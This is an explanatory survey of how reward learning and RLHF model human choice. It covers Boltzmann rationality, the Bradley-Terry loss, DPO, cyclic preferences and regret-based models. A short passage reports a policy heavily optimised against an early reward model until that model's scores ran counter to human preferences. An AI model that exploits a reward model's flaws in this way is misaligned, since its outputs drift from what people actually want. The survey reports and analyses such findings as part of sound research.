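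Ziebart and colleagues derived the exponential formula from the principle of maximum entropy. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. Many distributions over routes would reproduce the drivers' average mileage on each type of road and average number of each type of turn. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the highest entropy because it adds no preferences beyond those averages. This rule is sound for someone who knows only the averages, but it does not establish that drivers choose routes this way, and further data on individual drivers could show that they do not.

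Other derivations do describe a person making a choice. Pitis collects several of them:

- **Errors in perceiving value.** A person may see each option's value with a random error and pick whichever looks best. John Yellott showed in 1977 that if the errors are independent and come from the same distribution, Luce's axiom holds for three or more options only when that distribution is the Gumbel, a lopsided bell curve.
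- **The cost of attention.** A person may trade the value of a better choice against the effort of learning about the options. Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay showed in 2015 that one standard measure of that cost leads to a softmax, with extra weight for options that looked good beforehand.

These derivations give the formula a reasonable psychological interpretation, but each assumes a specific noise distribution or cost that would need to be checked in real people. Pitis adds another derivation, but it concerns how an artificial agent should choose, so it provides no evidence about people. He also observes that reinforcement learning researchers developed their methods largely separately from this literature and adopted the softmax without such a justification.

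The assumption is also more realistic than perfect rationality, because it allows for mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that it explains people's behaviour better on various datasets. Someone choosing between the two models in 2008 had good reason to pick the noisy one.

### One model for many kinds of feedback

The formula spread further when researchers began to infer preferences from other kinds of behaviour. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) showed that a single formalism could cover demonstrations, comparisons, pushing a robot away and switching it off. They treated each of these as a choice from a set of options, though the person often doesn't realise they are choosing. Someone who pushes a robot arm away from a vase could have pushed it in another direction or left it alone. The robot can treat the push as evidence that she prefers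 the resulting movement to the alternatives, and use the softmax formula to calculate how strong that evidence is.

This made it much easier to combine different kinds of feedback, because a robot can multiply the probabilities of a demonstration, a comparison and a push to score any candidate reward function. But it also made them all depend on the same assumption about people. Reward models in RLHF use the two-option version of the Boltzmann model, so training language models this way relies on the assumption as well.

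### A commuter and a kitchen

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, tested the assumption that mistakes are independent. They begin with a commuter who has three routes to work. Route B is the best, but she takes route A four days in a row. If routes A, B and C are worth 1, 2 and 0 to her and β is 1, Boltzmann rationality gives them probabilities of 24%, 67% and 9%. Four days of route A in a row then have a probability of about 1 in 280. The model still gives route B a 67% probability on the fifth day, because the rewards are already known and it treats each day's choice as independent.

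Laidlaw and Dragan propose that people choose a policy instead of a trajectory. In their model, the Boltzmann policy distribution, a person adopts a policy with probability proportional to the exponential of its expected total reward, and then keeps to it. A simplified version for the commuter has three policies, each of which takes a favourite route 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. Before any observations, the model gives route A a probability of 28%. After she takes route A on all of the first four days, A is almost certainly her favourite, and the forecast for A rises to 90%. Like Boltzmann rationality, the model assumes that good behaviour is more likely than bad, but it can learn that someone has a bad habit.

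They then compared models on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. Each model predicted a player's next action from everything that had happened so far in a game of about three minutes. In all three kitchen layouts, Boltzmann rationality was no more accurate than random guessing. The policy distribution predicted players nearly as well as a model trained to imitate other people's games, although it had used no human data before the game began.

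The comparison has two weaknesses. Most of the players' actions were "stay", or doing nothing, so a model can score well by always predicting it. When Laidlaw and Dragan left those actions out, Boltzmann rationality did better, though it still trailed both the policy distribution and the imitation model. They also used the same β for the two Boltzmann models, chosen so that simulated players would still earn some reward, instead of fitting it to people. A better β might have improved the result, but it could not have let the model learn a player's habits, because the formula ignores past actions at every value of β.

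In a second experiment, they trained artificial partners alongside each model of a human, then paired them with a program that imitated real players. The partners trained with Boltzmann rationality tended to do poorly, while those trained with the policy distribution did better in all three layouts. Giving the partners a memory of the player's past actions made little difference, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from adapting to individual habits.

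### Inferring values from a biased person

A robot may have to infer what someone wants from her behaviour, as well as predict what she will do. If its model of her mistakes is wrong, it can infer the wrong reward function.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) measured this in *Human irrationality* with simulated people, because experimenters cannot choose real people's biases and do not know their true reward functions. They started from the Bellman equation, which defines the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the situation it leads to, and changed one part at a time. Lowering the weight on future rewards produced short-sighted people, and distorting the probabilities of outcomes produced optimists, pessimists and people who overestimated their control over events.

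When the robot assumed Boltzmann rationality but the simulated person had a different bias, the robot's conclusions were sometimes worse than if it had ignored her behaviour and kept its initial guess. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because she cannot see a larger one further away. A robot that assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that she values the nearby reward almost as much as the distant one, and more observations of this kind would make it more confident in that conclusion.

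A robot that knew a person's bias could learn more from that person than from a perfectly rational one. In a driving simulation, Chan and colleagues gave the driver one of four reward functions and had the robot infer which one. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way under all four, so the robot learned almost nothing. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and merged normally otherwise. Watching these drivers removed about half of the robot's uncertainty, as much as narrowing four candidates down to two.

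In many cases, modelling the person as short-sighted, without knowing exactly how short-sighted, gave the robot much better results than assuming Boltzmann rationality. Chan and colleagues concluded that researchers should probably stop assuming rationality and work on models of people's biases.

But the robot cannot learn the bias from behaviour alone, because Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any behaviour fits any reward function. Collecting more observations does not help, since they already assume an observer who knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. Some of the simplest explanations that fit are ones nobody would accept, such as that the person wants nothing and just happens to act as she does, or that she wants to perform each action for its own sake and so by definition never makes a mistake. If a machine cannot rule out any reward function, then whatever it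 does, its loss under at least one of them will be at least half of the worst possible loss.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that researchers must add what they call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about a person's values or rationality that cannot be inferred from her behaviour. Boltzmann rationality is one such assumption, so their proof does not support dropping it without a replacement. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from demonstrations across similar tasks, and found this difficult without prior knowledge of the biases.

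### How accurate the model of a person must be

Every model of human behaviour will contain some error. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved two contrasting results about how much a small error matters. Both measure the error by KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

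The first result is that an arbitrarily small error in the assumed model can make the inference badly wrong when actions vary continuously, like the setting of a dial. Suppose a dial runs from 0 to 1, and an unknown number θ determines which end the person prefers. She follows Boltzmann rationality with one exception. When θ is almost 0, so that she prefers the low end, she greatly overrates a narrow range of settings next to 1. If the range is narrow enough, she still rarely chooses a setting in it, and the assumed model is almost exactly right. But if the robot's only observation is a setting of 1, it will infer that θ is close to 1, an error nearly as large as possible.

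Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the person's error has to fall exactly on the actions that the robot happens to observe. Their second result gives a condition that rules it out. If both the person's true behaviour and the assumed model are strongly log-concave in the reward parameters, then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

The positive number c measures how sharply the probability of the observed choices falls as the reward parameters move away from their best fit. Under this condition, halving the error in the model halves the upper bound on the error in the reward.

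Roughly, log-concavity means that if raising a reward parameter makes an action less likely, raising it further cannot make the action more likely again. For example, making chocolate more valuable to someone should never make her more likely to choose vanilla. Hong and colleagues also found an ordinary case that violates the condition. Someone stands in the middle of a three-by-three grid, and a number between 0 and 10 determines the rewards around her. Going up is best when the number is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. If she goes up, the number could plausibly lie in either range, so a small error in the model could move the best estimate from one range to the other.

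Hong and colleagues then checked the relationship on data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a robot that assumed near-optimal play misjudged where they were trying to land. As the researchers gradually blended the assumed model with one that imitated the players, the robot's estimate of the landing pad's position improved steadily. This is encouraging, but the test was unusually favourable because every step moved the model directly towards the players' actual behaviour, whereas a new psychological theory might fix one error and introduce another.

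In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate worked out which modelling errors still leave a robot with a reward function that recommends the right actions. With the formula over single actions, the robot can have the wrong β, or even the wrong shape of curve, as long as the actions a person takes most often in each situation are the best ones. But with any of the standard models, an error about how much the person discounts the future or how her environment works can lead to a reward function that recommends the wrong actions. In a follow-up paper, Skalse and Abate concluded that even mild misspecification can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

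Their condition helps explain why the assumption can work well in one setting and fail in another. A taxi driver who usually takes the best route satisfies the condition. Laidlaw and Dragan's commuter does not, because the route she takes most often is not the best one, and a robot that did not already know her rewards would conclude that she prefers it. Laidlaw and Dragan argue that if Boltzmann rationality cannot explain behaviour when the rewards are known, it cannot recover the correct rewards from behaviour. This holds for people with consistent bad habits, but not in every case, because a model can predict behaviour poorly and still identify the best actions.

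### Current practice

Anca Dragan co-wrote both the 2020 formalism and the studies with Laidlaw, Chan and Hong, so a researcher who had helped to spread the assumption was also involved in much of the testing. In *Optimized Misalignment*, a talk in which she announced that she would direct AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, she said of the noisy-rational model: "This is completely wrong. It can be useful, but nonetheless, it's wrong." She added that log-concavity is probably not true of human behaviour either, though it is almost true, and that she had made only a little progress after years of trying to model people better.

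The tests have not displaced the softmax, which Pitis still describes as the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning. New work often modifies the assumption instead of abandoning it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who are still discovering what they like, and one of its models assumes that their choices become Boltzmann-rational over time. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that standard methods treat β as fixed, and proposes changing it to reduce the influence of biased judgements, though someone still has to decide which judgements are likely to be biased. If one answer's reward is 1 point higher than another's, a β of 1 gives it a 73% chance of being chosen, while a β of 0.2 gives it only 55%. With the lower value, the model treats the person's choice as nearly random, so the choice has little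 effect on the learned rewards.

Other researchers model the cause of the mistakes. *More Than Irrational* (2025) attributes irrational behaviour to imperfect memory, with people acting sensibly on beliefs that have become inaccurate. This could account for repeated mistakes that Boltzmann rationality treats as coincidence. But the method assumes that both the person and the observer know how the environment works, and the paper says that its model of memory is probably too simple for realistic cases.

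Dragan suggested in her talk that large models might understand human behaviour well enough to help. Marcel Binz and colleagues have since tested one such approach in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They trained a language model called Centaur on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. In almost every experiment, it predicted the choices of participants left out of its training better than existing cognitive models did. But Centaur only predicts what people will do, and Armstrong and Mindermann's proof applies even to an observer who can predict people perfectly. To infer a reward function from Centaur's predictions, a researcher would still have to assume how people's choices relate to their values.

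## The Bradley-Terry model of human preference

Developers fit reward models using a logistic formula called the Bradley-Terry model, after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. They published it in 1952 as a way to rank items, such as foods in a taste test, from paired comparisons. Mathematically, it is Luce's choice rule with two options.

### From match results to a loss function

Bradley and Terry gave each item a positive strength, u, and wrote

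P(i beats j) = uᵢ / (uᵢ + uⱼ)

An item of strength 3 therefore beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. The loss for a reward model follows from this formula in four steps.

1. Write each strength as the exponential of a score, u = e^r. Strengths have to be positive, but a score can be any number, which suits the output of a neural network. The formula then becomes the logistic function of the difference, written σ(rᵢ − rⱼ).
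2. Replace the list of scores with a function. A league table needs one number per team, but a reward model has to score answers that nobody has compared before. A network r(x, y) therefore computes the score from the prompt x and the answer y.
3. Multiply together the probabilities of all the recorded choices, as if each were independent of the others. Call the preferred answer in each pair y_w and the other y_l.
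4. Take the negative logarithm and average over the pairs:

loss = −average of log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

The slope of this penalty determines how strongly each pair affects the network's training. It is 0.05 when the preferred answer leads by 3, 0.5 when the two are level and 0.95 when the preferred answer trails by 3, so training concentrates on the pairs the network gets wrong.

The second step is a bigger change than it looks. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between the answers of two language models. The Arena data it describes has 130 models and more than 1.7 million votes, or over 26,000 comparisons per model, which is plenty for estimating 130 scores. In reward modelling, each answer typically appears in a single comparison, so N answers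 come with only N/2 comparisons, while estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N log N.

The network compensates for this shortage by learning how scores depend on features of the text. Statisticians had worked out a simpler form of this extension by 1973. Sun and colleagues proved that the estimates of a network trained this way approach the true preference probabilities as the number of comparisons grows. Their proof assumes the Bradley-Terry formula, so it supports the second step but isn't evidence that people choose as the formula requires.

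### What the formula assumes

The Bradley-Terry model gives each answer one score, which stays the same whatever the answer is compared with. The model does not fit an annotator who cares most about accuracy when one answer contains an error, and most about style when both are correct.

The model also requires preferences to be transitive in a strong sense. If 75% of choices favour A over B and 75% favour B over C, the odds are 3 to 1 in each case. Under the model these odds multiply to 9 to 1, so exactly 90% of choices must favour A over C.

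The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two answers' scores, so it predicts that annotators will split in the same proportion over two excellent answers whose scores differ by 1 as over two terrible answers whose scores differ by 1. Preference data therefore don't determine the overall level of the scores, and developers have to set it. For InstructGPT, OpenAI shifted the scores so that answers written by its annotators averaged zero.

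A less obvious assumption is that the amount of disagreement among annotators depends only on the gap between two answers' scores. In Sun and colleagues' derivation, an annotator perceives each answer's true score plus a personal bias for or against that answer, and picks the answer with the higher total. The Bradley-Terry formula follows if the difference between the two biases has the same logistic distribution for every prompt and every pair of answers. Two answers about arithmetic must then divide annotators as much as two answers about abortion if the score gaps are equal. If the biases follow a normal distribution instead, the result is a model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. Sun and colleagues attribute the choice of the logistic version to a better fit, citing work on chess ratings, and to "mathematical convenience".

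### What became of the original caveats

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that this loss could train deep networks on complex tasks. Contractors compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game. The researchers then fitted a reward model to these choices, scoring each clip by the sum of the model's rewards over it.

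The researchers made three adjustments when applying the formula. If an annotator called two clips equally good, the loss counted half a win for each. If an annotator said that two clips were impossible to compare, the researchers left the pair out. They also assumed a 10% chance that the annotator had answered at random, because people have "a constant probability of making an error" however large the gap in reward.

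Ibarz, Leike and colleagues kept all three allowances in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), which combined the method with recordings of an expert player. They had only a few thousand pairs and said the random-answer term was meant to prevent overfitting to wrong labels.

Later work moved from games to text. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) asked annotators to pick the best of four texts. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) asked them to compare two summaries of a Reddit post. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), the InstructGPT paper, asked them to rank four to nine answers and converted each ranking into pairs. Many developers now use the reward trainer in Hugging Face's public library TRL, which expects a chosen and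 a rejected answer in every training example.

| Work | Equally good answers | Answers that cannot be compared | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Half a win each | Pair left out | 10% |
| Ibarz and colleagues, 2018 | Half a win each | Pair left out | 10% |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | No such option | No such option | No term |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Annotators could say so, but the loss needs a winner | No option described | No term |
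| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Pair left out | Annotators could skip unclear prompts | No term |
| TRL reward trainer | No place in the data | No place in the data | No term by default |

The 2019 paper, which applied the method to text, dropped the random-answer term, although Paul Christiano was also an author of that paper. Without the term, the penalty for a wrong prediction has no upper limit. If an annotator clicks the wrong button on a pair where the network scores the better answer 10 points higher, the penalty is 10, and the network can reduce it only by distorting its scores. With the 10% term, the predicted probability never falls below 5%, so the penalty never exceeds about 3.

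It is unclear whether this omission did harm. In these text datasets, two annotators agreed on only about 72% of pairs, so most gaps in score are probably modest, and the two versions of the loss are similar for such gaps. They differ most for extreme scores, which reinforcement learning pushes models toward.

Stiennon and colleagues' annotators rated their confidence on a nine-point scale, but the loss used only which summary won, so a hesitant choice counted as much as a certain one. When the researchers tried discarding the hesitant choices, the reward model got worse, which showed that low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones but still helped. TRL has an optional margin setting that lets a developer require a larger gap in reward for stronger preferences.

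Ouyang and colleagues also had trouble with the assumption that choices are independent. Nine answers to a prompt give 36 pairs, and each answer appears in eight of them. When they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together and averaging their losses. Lambert explains that the averaging also stops a prompt with nine answers from counting six times as much as one with four.

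### A loss with the formula built in

In 2023, Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on people's choices without a separate reward model. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, set out the derivation. Standard RLHF looks for the policy π with the highest average score after subtracting λ times its KL divergence from the starting model, π₀. This problem has an exact solution:

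π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible answers to the prompt x add up to 1. Nobody can compute it, because there are far too many possible answers. But the equation can be solved for the score:

r(x, y) = λ log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + λ log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. The term with Z(x) is identical in both, so it cancels and leaves a margin that a computer can easily work out:

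m = λ log(π(y_w|x) / π₀(y_w|x)) − λ log(π(y_l|x) / π₀(y_l|x))

The DPO loss is −log σ(m), where m is the margin. If λ is 0.1 and training has made the preferred answer 20 times as likely as it was at the start, and the other answer one-twentieth as likely, the margin is 0.60. That corresponds to a 65% chance of choosing the preferred answer over the other, and a loss of 0.44.

DPO depends on the assumption that only the difference between two responses' scores matters, because a preference model that also used the level of the scores would leave the normalising term Z(x) in the equation. DPO also makes the Bradley-Terry model harder to replace. A developer using RLHF can change how the reward model is trained without changing the reinforcement learning, whereas in DPO the Bradley-Terry model is part of the language model's own loss.

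This causes trouble when one answer always wins. The formula can reach a probability of 100% only with an infinite gap in scores, so the DPO loss keeps falling however far the language model moves from its starting point. The problem is common because developers often collect only one label per pair to save money, and a pair with one label always looks unanimous. Identity preference optimization (IPO), from Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, replaces the loss with (m − 1)², where m is the margin. As the margin grows from 1 to 3, the DPO loss falls from 0.31 to 0.05, but the IPO loss rises from 0 to 4, which pulls the model back.

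### Preferences that run in a circle

Suppose three annotators rank three answers to the same question. The first prefers A to B to C, the second B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. Each annotator is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in voting in 1785.

No set of scores can reproduce this pattern. If A beats B two times in three, and B beats C two times in three, the formula requires A to beat C four times in five, but A beats C only one time in three. The model fits best when it gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Its average penalty is 0.693, compared with 0.637 for a model that predicts the true percentages. The loss in accuracy is small, but the reward model treats the three answers as interchangeable even though a majority has a clear preference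 within every pair.

One person's preferences can also be circular. In 1969, Amos Tversky offered students choices between gambles whose prizes fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in steps of 25 cents, while the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24. He displayed the chances as shaded parts of a disc, so that the odds of neighbouring gambles looked almost the same. Students tended to choose the larger prize between neighbouring gambles, but the better odds between the two ends of the series. Six of the eight students in the main experiment showed this pattern. Tversky had selected the eight from 18 after a preliminary session, so the result shows that such cycles can happen, but not that they are common. In 2011, Michel Regenwetter and colleagues ran a similar experiment and concluded that nearly all their participants could have had non-circular rankings that varied from moment to moment.

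Votes on language models can form cycles too. In *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026) examined win rates from Chatbot Arena on questions about images. Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beat Gemini 2.0 Flash. They describe such violations of transitivity as quite common in real preference data. The only regularity they found in every dataset they tested was that one model beat each of the others more than half the time. In the image data, that model was Gemini 2.5 Pro Exp.

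The Arena result is weaker evidence about reward models. Each win rate averages over many voters and questions, so models can form a cycle even if no person has circular preferences about particular answers. A cycle could also disappear with more votes if one of its win rates is close to 50%. Still, Bradley and Terry intended their formula for ranking a fixed set of competitors, and even in that use it misses part of the pattern in the win rates.

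### Annotators who want different things

Ouyang and colleagues report that their annotators agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. This could be because they all share the same taste but pick the better answer only 84% of the time, choosing the other by mistake. The figure would also fit if they all agreed on 45% of the pairs and split evenly on the other 55% because their preferences really differed. A single score per answer describes everyone's preferences in the first case, but in the second it describes nobody's on the pairs where they split.

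Comparing pairs cannot reveal what kinds of annotators there are. Raheja and Pochhi present a proof of this, which they credit to Qin and colleagues. For example, in one population, half the people rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. In another, half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations, so even unlimited anonymous comparisons could not distinguish the two, although the compromise answer is B in the first and A in the second.

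According to the proof, identifying the types requires rankings of at least three answers. InstructGPT's annotators ranked four to nine answers at a time, but the loss then broke each ranking into pairs. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes a difference in research culture that may help explain why this drew little notice. Econometricians see determining whether data can distinguish one model from another as their defining problem, whereas reinforcement learning researchers usually generate as much data as they want with simulators and worry more about computation.

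In 2023, Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model fitted to mixed annotators scores answers in the order of their Borda count if every pair is compared equally often. Borda count is a voting rule that ranks each option by its average share of wins against the others. The scores follow this order because, at the best fit, each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Predicted wins rise with the score, so the answer with the most wins must have the highest score.

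Suppose 60 of 100 annotators rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A. A beats B by 60 to 40 and beats C by the same margin, while B beats C by 100 to 0. In total, A wins 120 comparisons and B wins 140, so the reward model gives B the higher score. It predicts that about 58% of annotators prefer B to A, although only 40% do.

There is some case for this outcome, because nobody ranks B last and 40 people rank A last. But a developer who fits a reward model uses this voting rule without having chosen it. Which of A and B scores higher also depends on whether C is in the dataset. Without C, A would have scored higher, because it won 60% of its comparisons with B.

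Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether their annotators differed enough to matter. They divided the annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested each model on the group left out. The models predicted the choices of annotators they had trained on 72.4% of the time and those of the left-out annotators 69.6% of the time. The drop of about three points suggests that most of what the models learned was shared across annotators. But OpenAI had only about 40 contractors and had screened them with a test, so the result is weak evidence of how far its users around the world agree.

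### How much the scores have to get right

Sun and colleagues offer the best defence of the default. They argue that a reward model is used to pick out good answers, so it only has to rank answers correctly. For three answers, scores of 0, 1 and 2 work as well as 0, 1 and 10. They call this requirement order consistency and show that the Bradley-Terry loss meets it. On this view, it doesn't matter much if the logistic curve has the wrong shape, as long as better answers get higher scores.

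Other losses have the same property. Sun and colleagues proposed training an ordinary classifier to predict whether each individual answer won or lost its comparison, and using the classifier's output as the score. They compared this approach with the Bradley-Terry model in more than 12,000 training runs, covering six language models, two datasets and six levels of noise in the labels. They found classifiers to be effective and more flexible, which suggests that the Bradley-Terry loss is sound but not necessary.

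The argument holds fully when a developer generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. It holds only partly for reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, because the size of each score also matters. Suppose λ is 1 and the starting model finds three answers equally likely. Under the exact solution above, the trained policy gives the best answer 67% of the time if the scores are 0, 1 and 2, and more than 99.9% of the time if they are 0, 1 and 10. Both sets of scores put the answers in the same order, but the second policy has lost nearly all its variety. Order consistency also doesn't help when preferences form a cycle, since there is no correct order to preserve, or when annotators disagree about the order.

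Reward models also have larger faults unrelated to the formula. Stiennon and colleagues asked people to improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether evaluators preferred the edited versions. When an edit shortened a summary, human evaluators preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time because it was biased towards longer summaries. When the researchers heavily optimised a language model against an early reward model, that reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preferences. They attributed the reward model's limits to its capacity and to the small, narrow set of comparisons it was trained on.

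### Alternatives and their results

Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which does without scores and treats training as a game between two policies. It looks for a policy whose answers people prefer at least half the time, whichever other policy it is compared with. In the three-annotator cycle, the solution is to give each answer a third of the time, as in rock-paper-scissors. In the example with 100 annotators, the solution is always to give A, because a majority prefers A to each of the other answers. The 40 people who like A least therefore get it every time, whereas the Bradley-Terry model favours the compromise answer. Better data cannot settle which outcome is preferable, because that depends on values.

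Nash learning needs a preference model that can represent cycles. A network can take both answers as input and predict the winner, but ranking many answers this way means comparing every pair. The general preference model (GPM) of Zhang and colleagues requires less computation. It turns each answer into a list of numbers instead of a single score. In the simplest version, each answer is a point on a circle, and the sine of the angle between two points replaces the difference in scores. Three answers spaced 120 degrees apart then form a cycle in which each beats the next about 70% of the time.

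Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) combined the two approaches in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*. Their hybrid model (HRC) adds a Bradley-Terry score for overall quality to a GPM component that represents cyclic preferences. They trained all three kinds of model on the same preference data and tested them on RewardBench 2, where a reward model usually has to pick the best of four answers.

| Preference model | Average accuracy, built on Gemma-2B | Average accuracy, built on Llama-3.1-8B |
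|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 55.93% | 70.10% |
| GPM, best version | 56.40% | 70.08% |
| HRC, best version | 57.63% | 70.95% |

The hybrid beats the default by 1.7 points on the smaller model and 0.85 points on the larger one, while GPM alone gains half a point on one and nothing on the other. Minor design choices produce differences of similar size. For example, removing one constraint from a second version of the hybrid raised its accuracy on the larger model by 0.58 points. Huang and colleagues emphasise the part of the benchmark with equally good answers, but it has only 102 questions, so the larger model's improvement from 73.53% to 74.51% comes from a single question.

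RewardBench 2 is also a poor test of the hybrid's main advantage, because most of its questions have answers that are simply better than the rest, which leaves few cycles to find. Huang and colleagues also tested the hybrid on artificial data they had built to contain cycles, and it learned them faster and more accurately than GPM. This result shows that the hybrid can represent cycles, but not how often they occur in people's judgements of answers.

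The gains looked larger once the researchers used the preference models to train a language model. With the smaller preference models and the same Nash-style training, GPM led to a win rate of 42.1% on a set of hard prompts, compared with 40.9% for Bradley-Terry. The hybrid reached 46.8%, but it also used a new training method, so the gain cannot be attributed to the preference model alone. In another test, a larger language model went from 38.4% before this training to 48.8% with Bradley-Terry and 52.2% with the hybrid and the new method. Bradley-Terry, the default, therefore produced about three-quarters of the total improvement. Other language models judged the responses in these tests.

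Practice has changed little. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial from October, still derives reward learning from the Bradley-Terry model and describes it as heavily used in RLHF. Raheja and Pochhi's comparison of seven leading training methods lists it as the preference model for four of them, including DPO. The other three, including IPO, change the loss or the kind of feedback, but none was designed to represent cyclic preferences. A developer with an existing reward model who switched to the hybrid would have more settings to tune and would gain a point or two of accuracy. The switch would not solve the more serious problem of whose preferences the scores represent.

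## Judging behaviour by summed reward

When Christiano and colleagues applied the Bradley-Terry formula to clips of robots and games, they chose to represent each clip by its partial return, the sum of the rewards collected within it. This assumes that a person comparing two clips ignores both the situation each one starts in and what would happen after it ends.

As researchers adopted the formula, they also adopted the assumption. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) lists twelve works that make this assumption, including the InstructGPT paper and OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT.

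Christiano and colleagues had noted that their clips usually began in different situations, which made people's comparisons harder to interpret. One of their results also suggested that people look ahead. In the racing game Enduro, annotators tended to favour any progress towards passing another car, and the program learned to play better than one trained on the game's real score. Two years earlier, Mark Ho and colleagues had found that people who train a program with rewards and punishments often signal how good an action is compared with the best available one.

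### Two cars near a wall

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. Let V be the value of a situation, the total future reward that someone could expect by acting optimally from then on. If actions have predictable results, the two measures of a clip with k steps are

partial return = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_k

regret = V(start) − (partial return + V(end))

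Each measure takes the place of the score in the Bradley-Terry formula, with the sign reversed for regret because less regret is better.

Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with two cars moving at high speed near a brick wall. Car A drives towards the wall, and its clip stops just before a bad crash. Car B starts on course for a crash but escapes with a scrape. Suppose a scrape loses 1 point and a crash loses 5.

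| | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Value at the start | 0 | −1 |
| Reward within the clip | 0 | −1 |
| Value at the end | −5 | 0 |
| Regret | 5 | 0 |

Car B's starting value is −1 because even the best driver could not have avoided the scrape. The partial return model compares 0 with −1 and predicts that 73% of people will prefer car A, which is about to crash. The regret model predicts that more than 99% will prefer car B.

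If chance affects the results, regret is the sum over all steps of V(s) − Q(s, a), where Q(s, a) is the expected total from taking action a in situation s and acting optimally afterwards. Suppose a $2 lottery ticket has a one in 1,000 chance of paying $1,000, so it is worth $1 on average. Buying it has a regret of $1 whether or not it wins, while the partial return is $998 if it wins and −$2 if it loses. Someone who judges by regret would criticise the winner's decision as much as the loser's.

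### What partial return leaves undetermined

A model of preference is useful for learning only if people who follow it reveal what they want. Knox and colleagues proved that an unlimited number of comparisons generated by regret always determines which policies are optimal. Clips with no mistakes have zero regret and all others have more, so the top-ranked clips show the best actions. In three settings, comparisons generated by partial return do not always determine which policies are optimal.

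Suppose a safe action earns 0, while a risky one has an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. The risk is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. Someone who always picks the clip with the higher partial return will rank winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so we cannot tell from her choices whether the risk is worth taking. If she sometimes made random mistakes, we could infer the size of the prize from how often she made them.

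Adding the same constant to the reward for every step changes the partial returns of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the predicted preference stays the same. But if a task can end at different times, the constant can reverse the goal. For example, a robot that loses 1 point per step until it reaches its destination should hurry. If 2 points are added to the reward for every step, the robot gains 1 point per step instead and should never arrive.

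The discount factor sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. It can determine whether waiting for a larger reward is worthwhile, but it has no effect on the partial return of one step, so comparing single-step clips cannot reveal the discount factor.

These proofs concern what each model's choices would reveal if people followed it exactly. Whether people do follow it requires an experiment.

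### The delivery experiment

Knox and colleagues recruited people online and taught them a game in which a van crosses a grid of 100 squares. Each move costs $1 or $2 depending on the road surface. A coin adds $1, a roadblock subtracts $1, reaching the destination earns $50, and hitting a sheep costs $50. After some practice, each person compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. The researchers removed data from people who had misunderstood the task, leaving 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

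They measured each model's average penalty, calculated as for a reward model, on choices it had not been fitted to. Always predicting 50% gives a penalty of 0.69, while the partial return model scored 0.62 and the regret model 0.57. The geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to people's actual choices was about 54% with partial return and 57% with regret. The regret model was clearly better, but both models left much of people's behaviour unexplained.

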